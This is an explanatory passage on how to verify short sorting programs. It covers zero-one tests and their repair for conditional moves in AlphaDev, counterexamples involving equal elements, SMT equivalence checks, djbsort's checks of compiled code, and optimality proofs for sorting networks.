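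The test set can omit only the pattern in which all elements are equal, because every register then holds the same value and the output cannot be wrong. Every other pattern must be tested because some compare-and-copy program with enough spare registers fails on that pattern alone.

Such a program keeps a copy of the inputs, sorts them correctly, and then checks whether they had the chosen pattern. It has no constants for recording the answer, so it stores one of the input values in a spare register, using the largest for "yes" and the smallest for "no". The register starts at "yes", and the program switches it to "no" if any pairwise comparison of the original inputs differs from the chosen pattern. If the register still holds more than the smallest value at the end, the program copies the register over the first output.

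The smallest complete test set for compare-and-copy programs has 12 lists for three elements and 545,834 for eight. The programs that make each test necessary are much longer than a kernel. A smaller set might be complete for programs with, say, at most 20 instructions, but that would require a proof.

### A program that sorts only zeros and ones

With eight elements, there are more than 2,000 times as many order patterns as zero-one lists, so Mankowitz and colleagues had good reason to try to extend the zero-one principle to programs with conditional moves. They first showed that the principle does not hold for these programs as it stands. Their supplement includes a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 zero-one lists of length four but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1.

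The program turns that list into 2, 2, 3, 4. This output is in order, but the 1 is missing and there are two 2s.

The first wrong output comes from the fourteenth instruction. By then, register P holds the smallest of the first, second and fourth inputs, register Q holds the larger of the second and fourth, and register T holds a copy of the third. The program compares T with Q, copies P into T if T is at least as large as Q, and stores T as the first output. The table shows these steps for the list 4, 3, 2, 1 and for the zero-one list made by replacing its 1 with 0 and its other numbers with 1.

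| | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| P, smallest of first, second and fourth | 1 | 0 |
| Q, larger of second and fourth | 3 | 1 |
| T, copy of third | 2 | 1 |
| compare T with Q | less | equal |
| if greater or equal, copy P to T | no copy, T stays 2 | copy, T becomes 0 |
| first output | 2 | 0 |

With zeros and ones, the comparison is a tie, which triggers the copy that brings the smallest value into place. With four different numbers, there is no tie, so the smallest value stays where it is. The equation behind the zero-one principle, N(f(a)) = f(N(a)), therefore fails. Applying the threshold function first and then running the program gives 0, 1, 1, 1. Running the program first gives 2, 2, 3, 4, which the function then turns into 1, 1, 1, 1.

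The program passes every zero-one test, but a check by hand shows that it sorts only three of the 24 permutations: 1, 3, 4, 2; 2, 1, 4, 3; and 2, 3, 4, 1. It even turns 1, 2, 3, 4, which is already in order, into 3, 3, 4, 4. Testing a single random permutation would reveal the fault seven times out of eight.

### The repaired principle and its price

The conditional move in the example followed a comparison of 2 with 3, but it would have copied the value 1, which is outside that range. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the zero-one principle holds if every conditional move involves only values within the range of the last comparison. They call this result the Assembly Zero-One Principle.

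Suppose the last comparison was between the values u and v, and the next instruction copies a value p over a value q under some condition. The theorem requires p and q to lie between u and v, inclusive, whenever a tie between u and v would have changed whether the copy happens. "Copy if less" copies when u < v but not on a tie, so the requirement applies when u < v. "Copy if less or equal" copies on a tie but not when u > v, so the requirement applies when u > v. The other two conditional moves work the same way with u and v swapped.

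The proof follows the one for comparator networks. It shows, instruction by instruction, that applying a non-decreasing function f before or after the program gives the same result. Copies and comparisons cause no problems. A conditional move could cause one only if f makes u and v equal and so changes whether the copy happens. But if f(u) = f(v), then f has the same value everywhere between u and v, including at p and q, so the result is the same whether or not the program copies f(p) over f(q).

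This theorem alone does not save any tests, because checking that p and q always lie in the range would still require running the program on lists of arbitrary numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, whose condition can be tested on zero-one lists. Whenever the last comparison on such a list is a tie, p and q must both equal the tied value. If a program meets this condition at every conditional move on every zero-one list, the first theorem applies to it.

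Zero-one tests reveal the problem because a threshold can separate a value outside the range from the values inside it. Suppose that on some list u is 2, v is 3 and p is 1. Replacing 1 with 0 and larger numbers with 1 produces a zero-one list on which u and v tie at 1 while p is 0, so the condition fails. The 26-instruction program fails this way on 1, 1, 1, 0, where the comparison ties at 1 and the next conditional move copies a 0.

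AlphaDev can apply the condition during the search by treating any conditional move that violates it as illegal. Zero-one lists are then a complete test set for every remaining program. For eight elements, this cuts the number of tests from 545,835 to 256, or 255 without the duplicate pattern. Mankowitz and colleagues say this let them go from six elements to eight with a similar amount of computation.

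The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so restricting the search to programs that meet it also excludes some correct ones. For example, a correct kernel can violate the condition by making a conditional move into a spare register that it never reads again. Excluding that kernel does no harm, but a shorter or faster one might also violate the condition, and the restricted search would never find it. Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may rule out the best programs.

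With this restriction, a variant of AlphaDev beat the human benchmarks by three instructions for six elements, two for seven and one for eight. The variant also had a different neural network, a different learning algorithm and correct but suboptimal programs to learn from, so the gain cannot be attributed to the faster tests alone. The result also leaves open whether shorter programs exist outside the restricted space.

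For three elements, the restriction would not have excluded either of the best-known discoveries. A hand check shows that AlphaDev's 17-instruction kernel meets the condition, as does the 11-instruction kernel from Ullrich and Hack traced in the first section. In both, whenever a comparison ties, the registers involved in the following conditional moves all hold the tied value. Eight zero-one lists are therefore enough to verify either kernel, even though the zero-one principle fails for conditional moves in general. Ullrich and Hack rule out zero-one tests for their instruction set and use permutations instead. This is correct for a search over all programs, but zero-one tests may still be enough to verify a particular finished program.

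The structure of AlphaDev's programs also explains why they are so well behaved. *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level* (Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) finds that they all follow the usual translation of a sorting network, except that some comparators lack their initial copy. AlphaDev could drop a copy where an earlier comparator had left the right value in a register. The paper turns this into a general method for shortening networks and shows that a variant of the zero-one principle holds for the resulting programs. If this analysis is right, AlphaDev's discoveries are much closer to ordinary sorting networks than the unfamiliar machine code suggests, and it would be sensible to search the restricted space.

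### Equal elements

In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Ullrich and Hack claim that their kernels do not need tests with equal elements. They argue that a kernel without constants can only compare its inputs with one another, and that the order of equal elements does not matter. Any kernel that sorts the n! permutations of the numbers from 1 to n would then be correct for all inputs.

The first part of the argument is sound and amounts to the lemma for lists without ties. The second part omits ties, which are a third possible result of a comparison. Ullrich and Hack's instruction set has a conditional move for "less" and one for "greater", and a tie triggers neither. On a list with equal elements, a kernel may therefore perform a combination of moves that no permutation produces.

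A small example, worked by hand, shows that the claim is false for their model. The program below sorts two elements, r₁ and r₂, with a spare register s. As in the executions that Ullrich and Hack print, s starts at 0.

| Instruction | Start 1, 2 | Start 2, 1 | Start 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| compare r₁ with r₂ | less | greater | equal |
| if less, copy r₂ to s | s = 2 | – | – |
| if greater, copy r₁ to s | – | s = 2 | – |
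| if greater, copy r₂ to r₁ | – | r₁ = 1 | – |
| copy s to r₂ | r₂ = 2 | r₂ = 2 | r₂ = 0 |
| output | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 5, 0 |

The program sorts both permutations of 1 and 2, but turns 5, 5 into 5, 0. It turns −5, −5 into −5, 0, which is in order but has lost one of the elements. It handles 0, 0 correctly because the leftover zero is the right value. The program therefore treats 0, 0 and 5, 5 differently, although they have the same order pattern. The lemma does not apply because the program uses a register that holds none of the inputs.

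A tester who allows programs to read a spare register before filling it can treat the register's starting content as one more input. For three elements and one spare register, the tester runs the program on all 75 order patterns of four values and checks that the three actual inputs come out sorted for each. AlphaDev's rule against reading unfilled registers avoids the problem, as long as a conditional move does not count as filling a register.

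Even with that rule, the permutations are not a complete test set. Take any correct kernel for three elements and add four instructions at the end:

1. Copy the third register to the spare.
2. Compare the first register with the second.
3. If the first is less, copy the second to the spare.
4. Copy the spare to the second.

If all three inputs are different, the first register now holds less than the second, so the second register gets its own value back and the output stays correct. If the input is 1, 1, 2, the comparison is a tie, the spare register keeps the 2, and the output is 1, 2, 2. The longer program is therefore wrong, even though it uses only Ullrich and Hack's instructions, never reads an empty register, and sorts all six permutations.

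The 11-instruction kernel printed in their paper does handle ties. It first compares the first and third inputs. If they are equal, the program skips the moves that follow, which makes no difference because the two registers already hold the same value. It next compares the second input with the larger of the other two, and the same is true if those are equal. Finally, it compares the second input with the smaller of the other two. If they are equal, the program skips its last two moves, but the first two registers already hold the smallest value. For example, 8, 7, 7 comes out as 7, 7, 8. The kernel therefore sorts all 13 order patterns.

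The program also sorts lists with ties correctly, because it meets the condition of the repaired zero-one principle. For any program that meets this condition, applying a non-decreasing function to the input gives the same result as applying it to the output. Every list with ties can be made by applying such a function to a permutation. For example, lowering 2 to 1 and 3 to 2 turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 1, so a program that sorts the first list must also sort the second. Permutations are therefore a complete test set for these programs, as they are for min-max programs. Ullrich and Hack's argument would be correct if it were limited to programs that meet the condition.

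Their search found 5,602 kernels of the same length for three elements. Most may well handle ties, but anyone choosing one for its speed should also test it on the seven patterns with equal elements. Testing all 5,602 on all 13 patterns would take 72,826 runs of 11 instructions, which a computer could finish almost at once.

For three elements, the six permutations and the seven zero-one patterns cover all 13 order patterns, because three numbers are either all different or have at most two different values. For four elements, the two sets cover only 39 of the 75 patterns, missing all those with exactly three different values, such as 1, 1, 2, 3. A program that passes both sets can still be wrong, so combining these two smaller tests is not a safe way to check longer kernels. Mankowitz and colleagues instead tested every order pattern, including ties, for up to five elements. They also released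 AlphaDev's sorting programs with exhaustive tests.

### Eighty inputs for the VarInt decoder

AlphaDev also produced a program for decoding VarInt, a task in which order patterns don't help. Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data, uses VarInt to write an integer as one or more bytes. Each byte carries seven bits of the number, starting with the lowest, and its top bit is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300 becomes 10101100 00000010. A decoder removes the top bits and joins the remaining groups in reverse order.

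Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded AlphaDev for speed and for correctly decoding 80 inputs that they had picked to cover common uses of the format. AlphaDev found a decoder without branches that was about three times as fast as the human benchmark. When the team rewarded short programs instead, AlphaDev cut the length from 31 instructions to 27. One of its tricks was a single addition that both tests and clears the top bit of a byte.

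That addition puts the decoder outside the class of compare-and-copy programs. It does arithmetic on its input with a constant, so a correct result for 300 does not show that the result for 301 is correct. Nobody has proved that the 80 inputs are a complete test set for any class of programs that contains this decoder, and it is hard to see how they could be. A decoder that ignored the fifth byte would be correct for every number below 268,435,456, and a decoder that got a single number wrong would pass unless that number was among the 80.

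A complete test would still have been possible without any lemma. The task involved inputs of up to five bytes, and there are 2⁴⁰ five-byte sequences, about 1.1 trillion. At a hundred million a second, a computer could try them all in about three hours, comparing each result with that of a decoder already known to be correct. The tester would first have to decide the correct output when five bytes carry 35 bits, since the number has room for only 32. Three hours is far too long to test each candidate in a search, but it is reasonable for the final program. For another of AlphaDev's tasks, a programming contest problem, Mankowitz and colleagues did generate an exhaustive set of inputs and correct outputs, and used it during the search.

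## Proving two sorting programs equivalent

Testing every order pattern is not enough to verify code that does arithmetic on its inputs, such as the portable minimum in djbsort. An equivalence check can verify such code by comparing it with a trusted program, such as a sorting network that has passed all its zero-one tests.

### From two programs to one formula

An SMT solver works on formulas, so the user first translates both programs into formulas. This is easy for a kernel without branches, because each instruction computes a new value from earlier ones. The translation gives each value its own name. The table shows the translation of a four-instruction comparator. The comparator starts with a in the first register and b in the second, and it should leave the smaller value in the spare register and the larger in the second.

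| Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|
| copy first to spare | s₁ = a |
| compare first with second | g is true exactly when a ≥ b |
| if greater or equal, copy second to spare | s₂ = b if g is true, otherwise s₁ |
| if greater or equal, copy first to second | t = a if g is true, otherwise b |

The trusted program here is the pair min(a, b) and max(a, b). The user asks the solver for two 32-bit integers a and b such that s₂ ≠ min(a, b) or t ≠ max(a, b). None exist, because s₂ is b and t is a when a ≥ b, while s₂ is a and t is b otherwise. If the solver reports "no solution", the four instructions are proven correct for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs. Testing those pairs at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

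Suppose a programmer swaps the last two instructions by mistake. The program then overwrites b before saving it, so both registers end up holding a whenever a > b. The solver finds a solution such as a = 2 and b = 1, and the programmer can check that the program returns 2, 2 on that input.

For 32-bit integers, solvers usually replace each integer with 32 true-or-false variables, one for each bit, and run a SAT solver on the resulting formula. The SAT solver rules out large groups of inputs at once instead of trying them one at a time. It can still take too long on a hard formula, leaving the user with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

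The integers in the formula must be as wide as those in the program. For example, a solver would confirm that the sign of a − b always shows which number is smaller if the integers were unbounded, but with 32-bit integers it would find a counterexample in which the difference does not fit in 32 bits.

The width of the values makes no difference for programs that only compare and copy, so *naive synthesis of sorting networks using z3py*, a short programming tutorial, uses ordinary integers to check comparator networks with Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Its code uses Z3 to search for an input that the network leaves out of order, rather than comparing the network with a second program. It counts the network as proved only if Z3 determines that no such input exists.

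The code skips the same-elements condition, which is safe because comparators cannot lose a value. A disabled line would have added a version of that condition, but it checks only that the same values occur in the input and the output, not how often, so the code would still accept a kernel that turned 2, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 2. An equivalence check avoids this mistake because the user never has to write the condition. The trusted network's output always has the right elements, so the output of any program that matches it does too.

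### Plain integers and records

For plain integers, a program is equivalent to a correct sort exactly when it meets the specification. This is because a list of integers has only one sorted version, with the values in ascending order and each repeated as many times as it occurs in the list. A program is correct if and only if it always outputs that version.

Two correct sorting programs can give different outputs when they sort records, which consist of a key to sort by and some other data. If Ann and Bob are both 30, a list of people sorted by age can have either of them first. A solver checking whether the programs are equivalent will then report a counterexample, although neither program is wrong.

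libc++ provides an example. The source code that LLVM publishes for the library contains a comparator that swaps two elements unless the first is smaller, so it also swaps equal ones. Ashouri (2024), in *[libc++] [sort] Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*, proposed a version that swaps only when necessary, which would also make the compiled code for three elements one instruction shorter. On integers the two versions are equivalent. On Ann and Bob, the existing comparator swaps them and Ashouri's leaves them alone.

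The opposite error is more serious, because a program that is provably correct for integers can lose a record. The 11-instruction kernel from Ullrich and Hack does this if its registers hold records (or the addresses of records) and its comparisons use only the keys. Suppose the input is Ann, 30; Bob, 30; Cat, 40. The kernel saves Ann in the spare register and, because Bob is younger than Cat, copies Bob to the first register while also leaving him in the second. It then compares Bob with Ann. Since their ages are equal, it skips its last two moves, and the output is Bob, Bob, Cat.

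On the integers 30, 30, 40, the same steps give the correct output because the two 30s are identical. The kernel was designed for integers, so failing on records isn't a fault, but the proof does not apply to records.

A check for records therefore has to use the specification itself, with the order condition applied to the keys and the same-elements condition to whole records. An equivalence check works again if the task requires a stable sort, which keeps records with equal keys in their original order, because the correct output is then unique. However, many correct sorting programs aren't stable.

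### AlphaDev's swap move

An equivalence can also depend on what happened earlier in the program, as with the swap move, which saved AlphaDev one instruction when sorting three elements. Mankowitz and colleagues explain it using a three-element network whose first comparator acts on the second and third positions. Let A, B and C be the values after that comparator, so B ≤ C. The network then compares the first position with the third, and the first with the second. The table shows what these two comparators compute and what AlphaDev's program computes instead.

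| Position | Last two comparators | With the swap move |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
| Third | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

A solver asked whether the two columns can differ will find a solution such as A = 2, B = 3, C = 1. The comparators turn these values into 1, 3, 2, while the swap move gives 2, 3, 2 and loses the 1. The columns differ whenever C is smaller than both A and B.

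Adding the condition B ≤ C to the formula removes every solution, because C can never be smaller than B and leaving C out of the minimum changes nothing. The two comparators are therefore equivalent to AlphaDev's version only under the precondition B ≤ C. The original comparators also need this precondition to sort, since they leave 2, 3, 1 in the wrong order.

A check can include the precondition in two ways. The user can add B ≤ C to the formula by hand, but must then prove separately that it holds at that point in the program. Or the user can include the first comparator in the formula and let the inputs be any three integers, so that B ≤ C follows. A tool that checked only the last two comparators would have to reject the swap move.

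The precondition also matters to anyone who reuses the code. libc++ now has a separate function for this step. According to a comment in LLVM's source code, the function assumes that the second and third elements are already in order. A programmer who called it on other inputs could lose an element, as in the example.

AlphaDev found another saving of this kind, the copy move, in a network for eight elements. It applies to three comparators on four wires with values A, B, C and D. The second output should be max(B, min(A, C, D)), but AlphaDev's version computes max(B, min(A, C)). This is correct if D ≥ min(A, C), which Mankowitz and colleagues say holds at that point in the network. Without that guarantee, the values 3, 1, 4, 2 would come out as 1, 3, 4, 3 instead of 1, 2, 4, 3. Few people would notice this precondition by looking at the network, because no single comparator on two of the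 four wires guarantees it.

### One constraint problem for each comparator

Both moves follow from the principle that some comparators don't need their initial copy, which saves the value on the upper wire in a spare register. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp found this principle in AlphaDev's programs. If a comparator swaps its two values, the program overwrites the copy, so its content doesn't matter. If there is no swap, the copy becomes the upper output. The program can therefore skip the copy if another register already holds the right value whenever there is no swap.

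The register to try is the one that held the value on the upper wire before the previous comparator there. In the three-element network, the last comparator compares B with M, where M = min(A, C), and the older register still holds A. Skipping the copy is safe if no integers satisfy all four of these conditions:

- B ≤ C, from the first comparator
- M = min(A, C), from the second comparator
- M < B, so the last comparator does not swap
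- A ≠ M, so the older register holds the wrong value

There are no such integers. If M < B and B ≤ C, then M < C, so M cannot be C and must be A. Without the first condition, A = 2, B = 3, C = 1 would be a solution, the same counterexample as before.

The method runs a query of this form for every comparator in a network, with constraints from the comparators before it, and deletes a copy whenever the solver returns "no solution". Searching for the exact pattern that AlphaDev found would be simpler but would miss some savings. In one five-element network, a proof that a copy is unnecessary depends on five comparators and uses both minima and maxima.

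The table compares the results, counting the instructions that load and store the values.

| Elements | Usual translation | AlphaDev | Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 43 |
| 6 | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| 7 | 78 | 76 | 74 |
| 8 | 92 | 91 | 91 |

For seven elements, the method removes two more instructions than AlphaDev did. For five elements, it removes one fewer than AlphaDev, because AlphaDev also reused a register that held a loaded input, and the method handles only registers that hold comparator outputs. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp see no reason why the method could not cover this case too.

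They then applied the method to networks with up to 128 inputs, built by Batcher's merging design. The formulas for large networks are hard for an SMT solver, so they shortened the formulas by leaving out comparators that cannot affect the two values in question. This cut the running time by about a third. Keeping only an eighth of the earlier comparators saved a further fifth and missed no deletions, but keeping only a sixteenth made the method miss a third of the deletions. Leaving out constraints can make the method miss a deletion, but it can never make the method delete a copy the program needs, because a proof from fewer constraints is still valid when the others are added.

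A larger gain came from replacing the integers with zeros and ones and using a SAT solver, which was at least ten times as fast for large networks. This works because of a variant of the zero-one principle. If deleting a copy is wrong, then on some input M < B but the older register holds a value R different from M. Since M is the minimum of R and another value, R must be larger than M. If every value up to M is replaced with 0 and every larger value with 1, M becomes 0 while B and R become 1, so the input is still a counterexample. Therefore, if there is no counterexample with zeros and ones, there is none with integers.

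This argument fails for other registers. Their value R may be smaller than M, and then a counterexample needs three different values, R < M < B, which zeros and ones cannot provide. A SAT solver would report "no solution", and the method would delete a copy that the program needs. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp tested this on networks with up to 64 inputs, using an SMT solver to recheck the cases that the argument does not cover. These cases were common, and the SMT solver found a counterexample over the integers every time, so relying on the faster check for them would have produced faulty programs.

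The practical benefit for larger networks is less clear. Batcher's network for 32 inputs has 191 comparators, which take 828 instructions in the usual translation. The method saves at least 17 of these, or about 2%. The shortened programs also need more registers, because they keep old values for longer. A 32-input kernel needs at least 33 registers even without the method, and most x86 processors have only 16 general-purpose ones. The program must therefore move values to and from memory, which could easily outweigh the saving. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp count instructions and do not time the sorting programs themselves.

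### Checking compiled code in djbsort

djbsort shows how a similar approach can cover much larger programs. People wrote its sorting code, so it is not a case of machine discovery, but its verification tools work on the compiled library and could find errors that a compiler introduced. djbsort's documentation from June 2026 describes three steps, which the tools repeat for each length of list.

The first tool turns the machine code into a long sequence of operations without loops. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols such as x₀ and x₁ in place of numbers and records the formula for each result. Because the list being sorted has a fixed length, the tool can calculate how many times each loop runs and write out every round.

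The recorded operations include subtractions, shifts and other operations on bits, because the compiler has translated every minimum and maximum into instructions that the processor has. The second tool applies rewrite rules, which replace expressions with equivalent ones. A simple rule replaces "not S ≤ T" with "T < S". More complicated rules replace a whole sequence of operations with the minimum of two numbers. If only minima and maxima are left, the result is a min-max program equivalent to the machine code. Otherwise, the check fails.

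A wrong rewrite rule could hide a fault by turning a faulty program into a correct one. The tool tests every rewrite on one random input, but this would miss a rule that fails only on rare inputs. A separate script therefore uses an SMT solver to check that the two sides of each rule agree on all inputs, for operands of various sizes. The documentation gives an example of the script checking a deliberately false rule, that a 128-bit value never equals one particular constant. A random input would have a chance of about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of exposing the error, but the solver quickly prints the one value for which the rule fails.

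The third tool proves that the min-max program sorts. Trying every list of zeros and ones is infeasible for 1,024 elements, so the tool relies on the structure of djbsort's code, which sorts short pieces and repeatedly merges two sorted pieces into a longer one. The tool splits the min-max program into parts that appear to be merges and tests each part.

A merge needs far fewer tests than a sort because both of its inputs are already in order. There are four sorted zero-one lists of length three and six of length five, so merging three elements with five takes 24 zero-one tests. Using lists of distinct numbers instead reduces this to the four tests in the table. The first published test set of this kind, from 1987, was one test short.

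| Sorted list of three | Sorted list of five |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 0, 1, 7 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 0, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Each row covers several zero-one tests, as a permutation does for a sorting network. In the second row, turning 7 into 1 and everything else into 0 gives the lists 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Turning both 6 and 7 into 1 gives 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Lowering the threshold for turning a number into 1 adds more ones to the list of five, so this row covers all six cases in which the list of three contains exactly one 1. The other rows cover the cases in which the list of three contains zero, two or three 1s.

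The number of tests grows linearly with the length of the lists. Merging two lists of 512 elements takes 513 tests, compared with 263,169 zero-one tests. Like AlphaDev's swap move, a merge is correct only under a precondition, which is that both inputs are sorted. The earlier merges guarantee this, and the tool has tested those too.

The documentation reports a run on a server with 128 processor cores that checked every length from 0 to 1,024 for four versions of the code: a fast one and a portable one, each for 32-bit and 64-bit integers. All 4,100 checks passed, in about 71 minutes. A later run covered lengths up to 2,048 for six versions compiled for 32-bit ARM processors, which are common in small devices. All 12,294 checks passed, but with only 16 running at a time, they took 302 hours. The tools also verified four versions for length 8,192, which needed more than 512 gigabytes of memory.

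Most of the verification time probably goes into analyzing the machine code. According to the 2019 edition of djbsort's documentation, verifying one version for 1,024 elements took 143 seconds on a single core. Symbolic execution took 76% of the time, rewriting 14%, and the merge tests 6%.

The tools can also reject correct code. When the developers first tried them on 32-bit ARM code, the check passed for 32-bit integers but failed for 64-bit integers, even with only two elements to sort. A 32-bit processor must store each 64-bit number in two halves and subtract the halves separately, borrowing from the upper half if necessary. The code correctly computed a minimum and a maximum, but no rule matched it. The developers added rules for the borrow and for the two halves of the result, and the check passed for code from the compiler gcc. Code from another compiler, clang, performed the same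 operations in a slightly different order and needed further rules.

A failed check therefore means only that the tools found no proof. Rewriting is weaker here than using a solver to check directly whether two programs differ, since a solver that finds a difference also gives an input that shows it. But the solver in djbsort's tools only has to check rules that cover a few operations each, not a whole sorting program, because the rewriting and the merge tests handle the rest. A direct equivalence check on a program for 1,024 elements would almost certainly be far too hard, given that Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp needed shortcuts for networks of 64 to 128 inputs.

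Bernstein (2026), who wrote djbsort, notes that a successful check at one length does not guarantee correctness at any other. The tools also depend on the merging structure. Sorting programs with a different design, such as one by Schnorr and Shamir that sorts on a grid, would need a new version of the third tool. So would most comparator networks that a search program finds, because nothing in a search requires them to be built from merges.

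### Solvers as searchers

The simplest way to find new sorting programs with a solver is to generate candidates and have the solver check each one. *naive synthesis of sorting networks using z3py* does this for comparator networks, starting with the shortest, and calls the search abysmally slow. Sorting four values requires five comparators. Four wires allow six different comparators, so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sequences of five. For five wires and nine comparators, there are a billion sequences, and each may need its own call to the solver.

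A better method is to search for a program that works on a few example inputs, then use an SMT solver to check it on all inputs. If the solver finds a counterexample, the search repeats with that input added to the examples. Ullrich and Hack compared this method with several others for finding a three-element kernel.

| Method | Time for three elements |
|---|---|
| SMT solver, all permutations given at the start | 44 minutes |
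| SMT solver with counterexamples, any input allowed | 97 minutes |
| SMT solver with counterexamples, permutations only | 25 minutes |
| Two other SMT-based synthesis tools | none found |
| Constraint solver (Chuffed) | 0.9 seconds |
| Integer linear programming | none found |
| Random changes to a program (Stoke) | none found |
| Planning program (Lama) | 3.5 seconds |
| Ullrich and Hack's own search | 0.1 seconds |

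The fastest SMT search allowed only permutations as counterexamples, so when it stops, it has proved only that the kernel sorts lists without equal elements. A tester would still have to check lists with equal elements. The slower search that allowed any input covers both kinds of list.

Ullrich and Hack let each previously successful method run for up to a week on a larger computer with a terabyte of memory, but none found a kernel for four elements. Only their own search and AlphaDev got further, both reaching five elements.

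Finding a program is harder than checking one because the solver has to choose every instruction and also make the result correct on every input. Ullrich and Hack count about 10²⁰ possible programs at the shortest length that can sort three elements, and about 10⁴⁰ at the shortest length for four. To check a finished program, the solver only has to look for one input that the program sorts incorrectly.

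The results depended heavily on how Ullrich and Hack stated the problem, so the failure at four elements does not prove that solvers cannot handle that size. Chuffed needed 232 seconds in one formulation. Adding two rules, which ban consecutive comparisons and fix the order in which a comparison names its registers, cut this to 0.9 seconds. Several other constraint solvers found nothing even for three elements. A better formulation might let a solver reach four, but the solver would have to handle a space of programs 10²⁰ times as large.

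Solvers have done better when improving an existing network than when starting from scratch. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp's method, which gives the solver a separate small problem for each comparator, matched or beat AlphaDev's program lengths for every input size from three to eight except five.

Ullrich and Hack also note that SMT solvers can help find programs that contain constants, which have too many possible values to try one by one. Sorting kernels have no constants, so they don't benefit from this advantage. It would matter more for a program like AlphaDev's VarInt decoder.

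## Claims of optimality and the reliability of the checker

A search that fails to find a shorter program does not prove that none exists. Ganesan's agents, for example, found no sorting network with 179 comparators for 31 inputs. To rule one out, someone would have to show that every such network fails to sort some input.

Proving that a program sorts every input usually takes far less work than proving that every shorter program fails on some input. For nine inputs, Robert Floyd found a sorting network with 25 comparators in 1964, and 502 zero-one tests are enough to confirm that it sorts. But each comparator can go on any of 36 pairs of wires, so there are 36²⁴, or about 2.2 × 10³⁷, networks with 24 comparators. Just listing them at a billion a second would take about 7 × 10²⁰ years.

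### Twenty-five comparators for nine inputs

Floyd and Donald Knuth had settled the minimum number of comparators for up to eight inputs by 1966, but the case of nine inputs remained open for almost fifty years. In *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (2014), Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues proved that Floyd's 25-comparator network for nine inputs is the smallest possible. Their method, generate-and-prune, starts with an empty network and alternates two steps. The first adds one comparator to every network in every possible way, and the second removes each network that another one makes unnecessary.

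As in the section on the zero-one principle, the search can drop a network P and keep Q if P can output every zero-one list that Q can. Codish and colleagues also allow the wires to be renamed before the comparison. Renaming turns any first comparator into (1,2), so the search needs to try only one of the 36 possible first comparators, and only (1,3), (2,3) and (3,4) as the second. Renaming can make a comparator put the larger value first, but a standard procedure converts any sorting network with such comparators into an ordinary one of the same size.

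| Comparators | Networks left after pruning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 59 |
| 10 | 55,991 |
| 14 | 914,444 |
| 20 | 1,107 |
| 24 | 8 |
| 25 | 1 |

On inputs of zeros and ones, a sorting network for nine inputs can output only the ten sorted lists, which every comparator network can also output. If the collection contained a sorting network, all the others would therefore be unnecessary, leaving only one. Eight networks remained at 24 comparators, so no network of that size sorts nine inputs.

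The pruning took more than 10 trillion comparisons between networks, each of which could involve trying 362,880 ways to rename the wires. Simple counts were enough to settle more than 70% of these comparisons. For example, if network P can output more lists with exactly three ones than network Q can, no renaming will fit P's outputs into Q's. The team estimated that the whole computation would take about nine years on one processor core. On 144 cores, it took almost eight days to reach 14 comparators and another five to reach 25.

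Codish and colleagues finished the proof in a second way. For each of the 914,444 networks with 14 comparators, they wrote a formula stating that ten more comparators could turn it into a sorting network. A SAT solver showed in less than 12 hours that none of the formulas had a solution. Without these starting networks, the solver had been unable to rule out 15 comparators in a week, even for seven inputs.

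The formulas did not have to cover every input, because if no choice of ten comparators sorts every list in a subset, none sorts all lists. When testing a program, by contrast, an incomplete set of inputs can let a faulty one pass. For about three quarters of the starting networks, it was enough to use lists in which only five neighbouring positions vary.

Both methods start from the same 914,444 networks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the program that produced those networks had wrongly discarded a promising one, both methods would have missed it.

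### From nine inputs to twelve

The minimum for ten inputs followed from an inequality that David Van Voorhis published in the early 1970s. Let S(n) be the smallest number of comparators that can sort n inputs. Then

S(n) ≥ S(n − 1) + ⌈log₂ n⌉.

Suppose the largest value enters a sorting network on one wire. It is the larger value in every comparison, so it ends on the last wire. Each comparator on its path lets the other value through unchanged, so deleting the path and its comparators leaves a network that sorts the other n − 1 values. The paths from all n wires to the last wire form a binary tree, in which each join is a comparator. A binary tree with n leaves has at least one path with ⌈log₂ n⌉ or more joins, so deleting that path removes at least that many comparators.

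For ten inputs, the inequality gives a lower bound of 25 + 4 = 29 comparators, and a network of that size had been known since 1969.

Harder (2020), in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*, showed that a sorting network for 11 inputs needs at least 35 comparators. By Van Voorhis's inequality, a network for 12 inputs therefore needs at least 39. Networks of both sizes were already known, so these are the exact minimums.

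Harder's program calculates how many comparators are needed to sort every list in a set of zero-one lists. Its main advance is a version of Van Voorhis's inequality that also applies to sets containing only some of the lists, which lets the program skip large parts of the search. For nine inputs, the search took half a second on a 16-core desktop processor, compared with 44 minutes for an improved version of generate-and-prune on the same processor model. For 11 inputs, it took 4 hours and 51 minutes on a 24-core server and needed 178 GiB of memory.

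The work grows so quickly with the number of inputs that Harder names memory as the biggest obstacle to handling more of them. For 16 inputs, the size Hillis worked on, applying the inequality four more times to Harder's result gives a lower bound of 55 comparators. That bound alone does not show whether the human design with 60 comparators is the smallest possible.

### Certificates and verified checkers

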